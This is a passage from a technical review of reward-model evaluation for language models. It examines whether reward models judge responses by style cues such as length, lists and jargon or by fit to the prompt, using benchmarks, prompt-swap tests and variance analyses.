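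Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in the data used to train the four reward models. When only one response had list formatting, raters had chosen that response 65.5 percent of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4 percent. On the rewritten pairs, the five qualities had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences.

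The correlations alone do not prove that training exaggerated the patterns. If jargon predicts the label 54.4 percent of the time, a well-calibrated Bradley-Terry model would give it a weight of ln(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18. That small weight would still decide every pair that differed only in jargon, so counting only which response wins makes a weak preference look strong. The negative correlation for people is harder to explain this way, because it shows that people disliked some of the qualities when rewriting isolated them.

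### Surface cues inside benchmarks

A benchmark can also reward style unintentionally. In the widely used *RewardBench* (2024), a strong language model typically wrote the better response and a weaker one wrote the worse response, so a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style. The benchmark also contains few pairs where formatting favours the wrong response. Zhang and colleagues found that bold text appeared only in the rejected response in at most 0.13 percent of pairs in any category. One of their reward models preferred bold text in 89 percent of controlled pairs and lists in 92.5 percent, but still scored 98.3 percent on the chat category after they removed pairs that differed in these formats.

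*RewardBench 2* (2025) uses new prompts written by people and more than two responses per prompt. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), it has 1,865 cases in six subsets, and each case outside the Ties subset has one correct response and three incorrect ones. In *UNMASK* (2026), Ravuru and Srivastava searched *RewardBench 2* for surface cues. They had a language model propose patterns as short code tests, such as one for more than three bullet points, and checked whether each pattern predicted the label in one part of the data and again in another.

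| Subset | Cue | Points to | Share of responses with the cue that have this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 81% |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 47% |
| Mathematics | Offer to solve the problem step by step | Chosen | 86% |
| Safety | Apology | Chosen | 89% |

The reported odds ratio of 6.39 implies that only about 42 percent of Focus responses with 300 words or fewer were incorrect. The signal is therefore stronger than it may seem from comparing 82 percent with the roughly three quarters of responses that are incorrect overall. A model that preferred short answers could gain points on Focus without judging whether they stayed on topic, while the usual preference for length would lower a model's score.

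The link between formatting and correctness also varies by subset. Headings are associated with the correct response in Factuality, while bullet points and bold text are associated with the incorrect one in Focus. A fixed bonus for formatting would therefore help on Factuality and hurt on Focus. None of the 95 candidate patterns predicted the label in the subset that tests precise instructions.

Ravuru and Srivastava call all these cues spurious, but an apology is often part of a correct refusal. They also did not test whether any reward model used the cues, which can't be assumed from the data alone. In their other experiments, one network relied on nine of ten cues, while another trained on the same sentence pairs relied on six.

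In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reward models beat guessing without an obvious stylistic cue. Gemini 3 Flash answered each of 2,830 questions twice, with instructions to meet a particular user's stated needs in one response and avoid them in the other. Human checkers rated the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting those needs and the second about 1.5. Both kinds scored above 4 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and the team's checks found no stylistic shortcut that a model could exploit.

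Without seeing the user's history, most reward models still chose correctly in 60 to 75 percent of pairs, and the best reached 75.9 percent. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what individual users want and what people want in general. The responses that met the user's needs also scored somewhat higher for helpfulness. In questions about society and culture, they scored 4.97, compared with 4.30 for the other responses. The models were probably relying partly on general preferences about content.

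### How often style and substance conflict

Hard pairs measure how susceptible a reward model is when style points the wrong way, not how often that happens. Suppose that styles match in half of ordinary comparisons, favour the better answer in 35 percent and favour the worse answer in 15 percent. With Skywork's RM-Bench scores, overall accuracy would be

0.50 × 74.7 + 0.35 × 89.0 + 0.15 × 46.6 ≈ 75.5 percent

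This is slightly above its 74.7 percent on pairs with matching styles, so the model's reliance on style would not lower its accuracy. The shares are invented, and ordinary answers rarely differ as much in length as RM-Bench's concise and detailed versions. Real errors may also be larger and easier to detect than a single changed word.

Conflicts between style and substance that are rare in random pairs can become common once a developer selects for high scores. If one response in 20 is polished but wrong, about 10 percent of random pairs include such a response. About 96 percent of best-of-64 samples include at least one, and a reward model that overvalues polish may select it.

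## Removing or swapping the prompt

Researchers can change the prompt instead of editing the two responses. This test needs no new human labels, but the meaning of the result depends on what replaces the prompt.

### Reward gaps under random prompts

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model with strong benchmark results, on two of its own training datasets. For each pair of responses, they calculated the reward gap under the original prompt, then under prompts picked at random from the same dataset. The new gaps were centred on the original values. They conclude that the model's preferences depend mostly on the responses, so it may rank the same responses wrongly under a new prompt.

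A random prompt usually lowers a response's score, as the margins in *Poolwise* show, but it lowers both scores in a pair. Suppose two answers about tax law score 4 and 2 under their own prompt, and −3 and −5 as replies to a request for a soup recipe. Both scores fall because the answers are now off-topic, but the gap between them is still 2.

A good reward model can also produce an unchanged gap, because the clearer of two answers may still be better when both are off-topic. If a request for a soup recipe gets two answers about tax law, the correct gap isn't obvious. Some raters would call the answers equally bad, and others would still pick the better written one.

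Responses also often reveal the task they were written for. Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, and one response says "17 × 24 = 408" while the other says "17 × 24 = 418". The second is false under any prompt, so a reward model that checks arithmetic would still prefer the first even if the prompt were replaced with a request for a poem. This preference looks task-general under a random prompt, although it depends on correctness, not style.

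### Splitting the reward gap into two parts

Mao and colleagues also change the prompt to estimate how much of each reward gap is general. They split the gap Δr between responses y₁ and y₂ into the same two parts as before, Δg and Δs, and look for a rule that determines Δg. The simplest rule is to average each response's score over many prompts and take the difference. They reject this rule using an extreme example. Response A scores a million on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while response B scores 0 on that one prompt and 1 on the rest. A's average is 1,000 and B's is 0.999, even though B scores higher on 99.9 percent of prompts.

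Their rule averages predicted preferences instead, because a probability can't exceed 1 however large the gap. Once the general part is subtracted, the rest of the gap must favour neither response on average:

average over prompts x of σ(Δr(x, y₁, y₂) − Δg(y₁, y₂)) = ½

In the extreme example, this rule gives A a general disadvantage of about 1 point, which matches the ranking on nearly all prompts.

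Mao and colleagues derive the rule from information theory. They require that the preference implied by Δs share no information with the model's preference averaged over prompts. A useless solution, where Δs is infinite and always favors the same side, also meets this requirement. To exclude it, they make the preference implied by Δs as unpredictable as possible across the dataset, and they prove that the neutral split is then an optimal solution.

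The average in the formula falls steadily as Δg rises, so a binary search using only the reward model's scores can find the value of Δg that makes it ½. In the football example, the answer naming Spain led the answer naming England by 0.6 when the user asked who won. Suppose the Spain answer trails by 1.4 when the user asks where the final took place, and the two questions are equally likely. Setting Δg to 0 gives an average of 0.42, so the correct value is lower. Setting it to −0.5 gives 0.52, so the correct value is higher. Continuing the search leads to −0.4, which means the England answer has a 0.4 advantage from its layout. Subtracting −0.4 from each original gap leaves a task-specific gap of +1.0 for the first question and −1.0 for the second.

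The football example works because both questions are natural prompts for the two answers. Real datasets rarely contain a second such prompt. Without one, the result depends on how much weight the original prompt gets in the average. In theory, each prompt's weight is its probability given the two responses. Mao and colleagues can calculate this from token probabilities if they have the language model that wrote the responses. For other datasets, they give the original prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among randomly sampled prompts.

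The choice of p greatly affects how the search splits a gap. Suppose a gap is 2 under the original prompt and 0 under every random prompt, so the preference depends entirely on the task. The search would split this gap as follows.

| Weight of original prompt | General part | Task-specific part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

With a weight of 1, the search treats the whole gap as general. Mao and colleagues describe this as a pessimistic estimate, because no other prompt has confirmed that the preference depends on the task. Exact probabilities would often give nearly the same result, because a response of several hundred words is far more likely under its own prompt than under a random one. The original prompt would therefore get almost all the weight. This makes their general part useful for comparing pairs, but its size doesn't measure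 how much of a preference the response alone would produce.

The split also assumes that the reward is the sum of the two parts, which may not be true of a real reward model. Mao and colleagues simulated a reward that multiplies task-specific quality by relative length. Most pairs where the chosen response was shorter still received a smaller general gap, so the method could find pairs that went against the length preference even though its values were inexact.

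### Training on pairs with small general gaps

Mao and colleagues used these estimates to decide which pairs a reward model should learn from at each step. They calculated how far the general part favours the chosen response in each pair, then split the pairs at a threshold that moves during training. The model learns from the pairs where the general part favours the chosen response less. The others return to the dataset and can be reconsidered a limited number of times.

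Because of the shape of the loss, the effect of an update can depend on which response general qualities favour. If they already strongly favour the chosen response, the update may do no more than strengthen the model's preference for those qualities. If they favour the rejected response, the model can lower its loss by learning more about the task or by weakening a general preference that was wrong for this pair.

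Mao and colleagues first tried the method on the two small datasets they had built to mislead a reward model. On the one where 80 percent of chosen responses were longer, it raised a 1B model's average RewardBench score from 50.6 to 55.8 percent. On the one with reversed labels, it raised the score to 51.6 percent, almost level with the model trained only on the original records, so it undid nearly all the damage from the reversed records but gained nothing from them. Guessing gives about 50 percent, so these models performed poorly with or without the method.

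The larger experiment used 300,000 pairs from a public mixture of preference data and a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. Mao and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with RRM, which is based on Liu and colleagues' causal graph and adds records that combine prompts with responses to other prompts.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | RRM | Small general gaps first |
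|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Chat Hard | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Safety | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Reasoning | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

These figures are averages over three training runs, and the overall averages varied by only 0.01 to 0.02 between runs. A reward model built on Mistral 7B improved from 0.66 to 0.75. Mao and colleagues also used reward models trained on SHP to select pairs for DPO. The resulting policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 40.6 percent with their method and 30.5 percent with ordinary training. Selecting the best of 32 responses gave 44.7 percent with their method and 35.8 percent with ordinary training. Because these win rates control for length, longer answers are unlikely to explain the gains.

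The largest gain was in safety, where a fixed preference for refusing or complying does badly because the right choice depends on the request. This fits the idea that the method makes reward models use the prompt more. But the method may also help simply because it selects many pairs that are difficult for the model. The original prompt always enters the average, so a pair with a small general gap tends to have a small total gap too. Mao and colleagues discuss choosing pairs by their total gap, but they compare their method only with ordinary training and RRM. A comparison with selection by total gap would show how much the split itself contributes.

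### Deleting the question from mathematics problems

A random prompt can introduce an unrelated request that the responses contradict, and deleting the prompt avoids this problem. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* describes this test on four reward models for mathematics. These models were trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect, not on human preferences, so the results can show how a reward model uses a question but not what one learns from pooled comparisons.

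The researchers deleted the question, swapped it for the question from another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Changing the numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When a reward model ranked up to 32 solutions to the same problem, deleting the question also preserved the order better than swapping the question or removing the first half of each solution.

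They then used the scores for best-of-n selection. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks. The Skywork models selected from 16 solutions generated by a 7B mathematics model, and the Llama models selected from 8 solutions generated by a 1B general model.

| Reward model | No selection | Original question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
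| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, trained on whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, trained on steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Selection adds only a few points of accuracy, so even the small loss from deleting the question can be a sizable share of the gain. The loss ranged from 7 percent of the gain for the larger Skywork model to 29 percent for the Llama model trained on whole solutions. Deleting the question hurt that Llama model's accuracy slightly more than deleting the second half of every solution, which left accuracy at 32.6 percent. The paper's general conclusion that the question matters little is therefore too strong for this model.

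Substituting a wrong question reduced the gain far more than removing the question did. It eliminated about half of the gain for the smaller Skywork model, nine tenths for the larger one, and all of it for both Llama models. Reward models that ignored the question would have chosen the same solutions in every condition, so these models evidently compare the solution with the question when one is provided. They can also infer much of a missing question from the solution.

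The researchers interpret the results as a preference for consistency over real understanding of the problem. But consistency with the question is part of being correct, since a flawless derivation from the wrong numbers gives the wrong answer. A harder test would use equally coherent solutions that differ only in whether they solve the problem in the prompt.

Replacing the questions with random ones ruined the selection of solutions here, but replacing the prompts with random ones did not shift the centre of Mao and colleagues' reward gaps. The training goals may explain the difference. A model that estimates the probability of correctness should score every solution to the wrong problem near zero, so their order would be mostly noise. The Bradley-Terry loss only compares two responses to the same prompt, so it does not push their scores together when both are off-topic.

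### Training on the beginning of each response

A reward model could also ignore much of the response. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept the prompt but only the first part of both responses in every training pair. They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B on three datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The table gives accuracy in percent by the share of each response kept.

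| Training data | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |

Using half of each response matched or nearly matched the results from the full data on all three datasets. The apparent improvement on RLHFlow comes almost entirely from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 59.8 to 83.7 percent, while chat and safety fell slightly. Such a large jump in one category may reflect unstable training of a small model more than any benefit of shorter responses.

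DPO gave a similar result. Llama 3.1 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5 percent on AlpacaEval before training, 24.9 percent after training on full responses and 25.2 percent after training on the first halves. Training on only the first quarter of each response produced no gain.

Qi and colleagues call this a shallow preference signal and warn that training may align only the opening of an answer. But an early signal isn't necessarily superficial. The opening shows whether a response is a refusal, how confident it sounds and often how it is formatted, and it may also contain the answer. In Qi and colleagues' example, a user asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and the first sentence of each response is enough to tell which response is right.

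On separate UltraFeedback tasks, average accuracy was 70.5 percent with only the first tenth of each response, compared with 88 percent for full responses. Accuracy fell by 22 points for instruction following and 21 points for truthfulness, but by only 11 for honesty. Honesty may have fallen less because the first sentence can show a response's tone and level of certainty, while a reader needs more text to see whether it follows every instruction or gets its facts right.

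These models could always read the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether they used it. Repeating the training without prompts would help show whether they did. If the first tenth of each response still predicted the labels equally well, most of the early signal would have to come from the responses alone.

### Response-only baselines

Researchers in natural language inference developed a systematic version of this test. The task is to decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "A man is playing the guitar on stage" contradicts the hypothesis "The man is asleep". A hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier trained and tested without the premises. Because the label describes a relation between two sentences, this classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label, but such classifiers did much better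 on widely used datasets. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in them, such as often using negation in contradictions.

The equivalent for preference data is a reward model trained and tested without prompts. The deletion experiment above instead removes the prompt from the input of a model trained with prompts. This shows how much the model relies on the prompt, but it also gives the model an input unlike anything in its training. A model trained without prompts avoids this problem and shows how well the responses alone predict the labels. It doesn't show whether a model that sees the prompt also predicts them from the responses alone.

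Suppose a full reward model agrees with raters on 72 percent of new pairs and a response-only model agrees on 68 percent. Since guessing would agree on 50 percent, the responses alone would account for 18 of the 22 points above chance. The prompt might still determine many more choices than the remaining 4 points suggest, because a response that restates its task reveals part of the prompt to the response-only model. Movva and colleagues ran a small-scale version of this comparison and found that adding the prompt barely improved their predictions from embeddings.

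A high score from a hypothesis-only model reveals a flaw in a language inference dataset, because nothing in the hypothesis alone should settle the label. In preference data, however, a response-only model can score well for good reasons. An answer that contradicts itself or breaks off mid-sentence is usually worse whatever the user asked. Researchers could separate these reasons from superficial ones by adding a baseline that sees only length, formatting and tone. The difference between the two baselines would show how much the content of a response predicts beyond its style.

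### Prompts that should reverse the ranking

When two prompts call for opposite rankings of the same two responses, as the football questions do, a reward model that ignores the prompt must get one of the rankings wrong. Each of these prompts has a known right answer, unlike a random prompt. Restating the task in the response doesn't help, because the model still has to check which task the user set.

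Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built such a test from four datasets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. They paired prompts that were similar but not equivalent. In one pair, the prompts ask for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow) and in additive models (red, green and blue). For each prompt, the reward model has to score the matching answer above the other prompt's answer.

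| Dataset | Reward model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 50.1% | 81.0% |
| Translation | 56.4% | 89.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 60.1% | 83.0% |
| Summarisation | 47.7% | 78.0% |
| Average | 53.6% | 82.8% |

The reward models, built on LLaMA 7B, did little better than guessing. The human figures come from three of the researchers, who judged 100 examples. In translation, the model often failed to identify which English sentence matched the German one in the prompt. Ordinary training may never have required this, since both responses in a training pair translate the same sentence and one may be better only because it reads more fluently.

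Shen and colleagues also trained one model on all four tasks together. It scored 53.0 percent, so pooling didn't help the model connect answers with prompts. The researchers suggest the tasks may have too little in common. But the models trained on a single task did almost as badly, so pooling can't be the main cause of the failure.

In a second version of the test, the response stayed fixed and the model had to score it higher under the response's original prompt than under the other one. The average was 49.4 percent, compared with 81.7 percent for people. This is weaker evidence of neglect, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

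More recent reward models do considerably better on a related test. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 requests in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. The responses differ in formality, conciseness, technical level, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts per request, each designed to make a different response the best choice. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a terse, formal answer, while a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community workshop calls for a long, casual one.

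A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order for every prompt, so it would get half of the pairwise comparisons right and pick the best response for one prompt in four. The table compares this baseline with some of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt | 50.0% | 25.0% |
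| Tulu 3 8B, trained with DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.7% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted to rank responses | 69.8% | 49.3% |

The best models clearly use the prompt, but the figures also limit how often they do so successfully. Each pair of responses appears under two prompts that call for opposite rankings. If a model reverses its ranking correctly for a share q of the pairs and reverses it in the wrong direction for a share w, its accuracy is

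½ + ½(q − w)

An accuracy of 70 percent means that q exceeds w by 40 percentage points. If the best reward model made no wrong reversals, it changed its preference correctly for 40 percent of pairs and kept the same preference under both prompts for the other 60 percent. Some wrong reversals are likely, and at the same accuracy each one implies another correct reversal, so the model kept the same preference for at most 60 percent of pairs.

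Those fixed preferences can arise because general qualities outweigh the fit between response and prompt, as in swamping, or because the prompts don't distinguish the responses well enough. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses. Two other models reviewed them, but people checked only a fifth of the cases. The low scores in reasoning, where the best reward model ranked 65.9 percent of pairs correctly, may partly reflect small differences between the responses. Zhou and Li point out that derivations and explanations of code leave less room for variation in style.

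Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning also affects the ranking. Zhou and Li wrote each prompt in three ways. The best reward model ranked all four responses in the same order across the three wordings for only 58 percent of prompts, and Qwen3 235B did so for 16 percent. So when a model's preference changes with the prompt, that is not always evidence that it has understood the task. A model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, so consistency is useful only together with accuracy.

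RMGAP tests whether a reward model can match style to the user's request. Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code for correctness, so choosing the right response on those items never depends on finding an error. Shen and colleagues' test does include different correct answers, but the models they tested are now old. Neither result shows how well current reward models follow a prompt that changes which answer is factually right.

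Some developers have begun to add training pairs that make the prompt harder to ignore. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite prompts to be slightly off-topic, then had a stronger language model answer the rewritten prompts. Those answers became the rejected responses to the original prompts, while a weaker model supplied the chosen ones. The rejected response is likely to be the more polished of the two, so a reward model has to compare both responses with the prompt to rank the pair correctly.

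## How much reward variance the task explains

Another way to study a reward model is to divide the variance in its scores into parts that come from the prompt, the response, and the fit between them. The results are easy to misread because the part that comes from the prompt alone is the same for every response to that prompt, so it doesn't affect which response scores higher.

### Scores have no fixed zero

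As Zhao proved, adding the same amount to every score for one prompt changes no predicted preference. If c(x) is an amount that depends only on the prompt, the new score is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

and the reward gap between responses A and B is

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The two versions therefore have the same Bradley-Terry loss, the same accuracy on pairs and the same best-of-n choices.

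Two reward models can have the same score gaps between responses to each prompt but differ greatly in their between-prompt variance share, the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompt averages. Suppose one model gives scores of 1 and −1 to the two responses under each of two prompts. Both prompts average 0, so the share is 0. A second model gives the same scores, except that it adds 10 to both scores for the second prompt, making them 11 and 9. The gap within each prompt is still 2 and the variance within each prompt is still 1, but the variance of the prompt averages is now 25, so the share is 25/26, or about 96 percent.

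In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give the general formula:

new share = (V_a + V_c + 2C) / (V_a + V_c + 2C + V_e)

V_a is the variance of the original prompt effects, V_c the variance of the added constants, C the covariance of the two, and V_e the variance within prompts. With suitable constants, the share can take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

A low share also doesn't show that a model ignores the task. In the football example, a model could score the right answer 1 and the wrong answer −1 under both questions. The share would then be 0, even though the question alone determines which answer scores higher.

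Other kinds of training data do fix the constant. Ratings fix it because a model trained to predict them has to match each rating, not only the differences between ratings. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would also fix it, except for one constant shared by the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model allows such comparisons. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, raters would label them more accurately, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality.

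### Similar accuracy with different shares

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by training a 1.7B Qwen3 model in several ways on the same 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2. One version learned to predict the helpfulness rating of each response. A second kept the gap between the two ratings in each pair but shuffled the average ratings among the pairs. A third learned only the gaps, and a fourth used the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

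| Training target | Between-prompt share | Correct on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.33 | 74% |
| Ratings with shuffled averages | 0.20 | 76% |
| Rating gaps only | 0.46 | 77% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.54 | 75% |

The share of reward variance that the task explains nearly tripled from the lowest version to the highest, while accuracy varied by no more than three points. Training settings such as the learning rate explain part of the difference, since the Bradley-Terry share fell to 0.41 with the settings used for the ratings. Chance also explains part of it, as the five Bradley-Terry models differed only in their random seed and had shares from 0.46 to 0.64.

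### Reward models and human ratings

*Poolwise* also compares released reward models with human raters. The six main models have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two Skywork models and Tulu 3 learned from pairwise preferences, while ArmoRM, URM and DPA learned from ratings. All six scored four responses to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts and two responses to each of 519 HelpSteer2 prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and repeated the scoring.

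| Between-prompt share | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Six reward models | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Six reward models, fixed instruction | 0.47 to 0.79 | 0.44 to 0.59 |

The estimate of −0.01 is indistinguishable from zero. Noise may explain much of the difference between people and models on HelpSteer, because only one person rated each response and random error lowers the share. Correcting for this error raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable one assumes the ratings are.

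On HelpSteer2, the share is near zero even after correcting for noise. Raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other and may have rated each relative to the other. But the datasets also use different raters and sources of responses, so the cause is unclear. The share also depends on what people rate. In HelpSteer2's training data, it was 0.02 for helpfulness and 0.64 for complexity, presumably because the subject of a question largely determines how complex the answers are.

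The reward models' between-prompt shares remained high under the fixed instruction because responses to the same prompt resemble each other. Two answers to a coding question both contain code, for example, so a model that scored code above poetry would have a high between-prompt share even without access to the prompts.

The prompt affects how closely a model's average scores match human ratings. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a model's average score for a prompt and the average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts and −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction. Average scores still varied between prompts with the fixed instruction, but that variation had almost no relation to human judgments of quality.

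### Predicting the average score from the prompt

Since Bradley-Terry training leaves c(x) free, a reward model's average score for a prompt could be arbitrary. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. They took 4,000 prompts, sampled 32 responses to each from five language models, and averaged the scores from each of three reward models. They fitted a linear model to predict this average from an embedding of the prompt, training on half of the prompts and testing on the other half.

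The table gives the range of R² across the five language models. R² is the fraction of the variation in average scores that the predictions explain. A value below zero means the predictions were worse than always guessing the overall average.

| Prompts | OpenAssistant | GRM-2B | InternLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.44 |
| Coding | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.36 |
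| Mathematics | 0.19 to 0.34 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Instruction following | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.09 to 0.19 | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| General chat | 0.39 to 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

The averages are therefore far from arbitrary, though the embedding explains little of their variation in some categories. A similar test in *Poolwise* explained 7 to 31 percent of the variation for the six main reward models on HelpSteer2. The lower figures may partly reflect noise, since each average there came from only two responses.

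Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two explanations. Preference datasets contain many prompts with few responses each, so scoring all prompts on a single scale may help a reward model generalise. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt. If so, a task-general preference would make a prompt's average score predictable, because some prompts lead to more refusals than others.

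Task difficulty probably contributes to the variance as well. In another experiment, Hasanaliyev and colleagues replaced the reward model with multiple-choice questions scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The average reward is then the probability of a right answer, with no arbitrary constant. Predictions of this average from the prompt were still accurate enough to help choose which language model should answer each question.

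Choosing between language models is also a better test of reward gaps, because c(x) cancels when one language model's predicted score is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. With two of the three reward models, choosing a language model for each prompt gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than using the best language model in each category. So the prompt predicts gaps in more detail than its broad category does. But the responses also change with the prompt. If one language model uses more lists when asked for travel advice, a fixed bonus for lists would also make the gap predictable.

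### Strong effects on scores and weak effects on gaps

Keeping the responses fixed avoids this problem. *Poolwise* rescored each HelpSteer2 response under four randomly chosen wrong prompts, which lowered the average score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the reward model. Responses scored highest under their own prompt 88 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. Rewording the original prompt moved scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average.

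The original prompts had no such advantage when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same stock reply. The effect therefore comes from the match between prompt and response, not from a general tendency for the original prompts to score higher.

Another analysis fitted all the scores together, with effects for the response, the prompt and whether the two matched. Matching had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times that of the response. Which wrong prompt was used mattered about as much as which response was scored.

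Mao and colleagues found that reward gaps stayed stable under random prompts. The match between prompt and response can still have a large effect on reward, because both scores in a pair can fall together. If two responses score 5 and 3 under their own prompt, and 1 and −1 under a wrong one, the match accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the four scores, but the gap stays at 2. A reward model can therefore be very good at detecting off-topic answers and still rank two on-topic answers entirely by general qualities.

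The six reward models did not behave this way on HelpSteer, however. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much scores rose with human helpfulness ratings among responses to the same prompt, scoring the responses first under the original prompt and then under random wrong ones. They report this slope in standard deviations of the score per standard deviation of the rating, and the constant c(x) does not affect it.

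| Reward model | Fall in score under wrong prompts | Slope, own prompt | Slope, wrong prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 3.45 | 0.39 | −0.15 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 3.05 | 0.34 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 1.19 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.95 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| URM 8B | 2.63 | 0.41 | −0.17 |
| DPA 7B | 3.57 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Under the wrong prompts, the slopes fell by at least half, and three became negative. They would have stayed the same if these models had ranked responses by general qualities alone. A negative slope means that responses people found more helpful scored lower under the wrong prompt, perhaps because a helpful answer is more specific to its own question and so fits a different one less well. Wrong prompts with wording close to the original gave much the same slopes.

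On HelpSteer2, all the slopes stayed positive under random wrong prompts. Tulu 3 kept about three quarters of its original slope, while the other models kept a third or less, so it seems to rely more on general qualities than they do. Its score also fell the least on both datasets.

These results disagree with Mao and colleagues' finding. One possible reason is that they tested a reward model on its own training data, where it may have memorised which responses won. The slopes also capture only the part of a gap that varies with helpfulness ratings. If helpful and unhelpful answers used equal amounts of bold text, a fixed bonus for bold could remain under every prompt without affecting the slope.

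### What accounts for the gaps

HelpSteer2's five ratings of each response together account for 31 to 42 percent of the variation in the six models' scores within prompts, but only 6 to 33 percent of the variation between prompts. The first range matters for ranking because only variation within a prompt produces score gaps between the responses being ranked.

That range combines correctness, which depends on the question, with coherence, which a reader can often judge from the response alone, so it doesn't measure the task-specific part. The remaining 58 to 69 percent isn't necessarily style, because some of it may come from real differences in quality that noisy ratings missed, and some from formatting, which nobody rated.

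Length alone accounted for at most 12 percent of the variation within prompts on HelpSteer. The figure was higher for some models on HelpSteer2, with a 95 percent interval of 18 to 39 percent for DPA. Even where the share is small, length could explain much of a policy's gains in training, since the policy can write far longer answers than those in the dataset.

### When the average score matters

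*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how agreement about prompts can hide weak agreement about responses to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 Arena prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores.

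The overall correlation between the two was 0.47, but within prompts it was only 0.27. One can calculate how much agreement within prompts contributed to the overall figure:

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had better responses on average, which doesn't help choose among responses to the same prompt. Selecting GPT-5's highest-scoring response achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

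The correlation within prompts was low partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt often tied. On a set of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 achieved 61 percent of the possible improvement when Landesberg had it compare responses directly, and 21 percent when it scored them separately. The low correlation therefore understates how well GPT-5 could tell responses apart.

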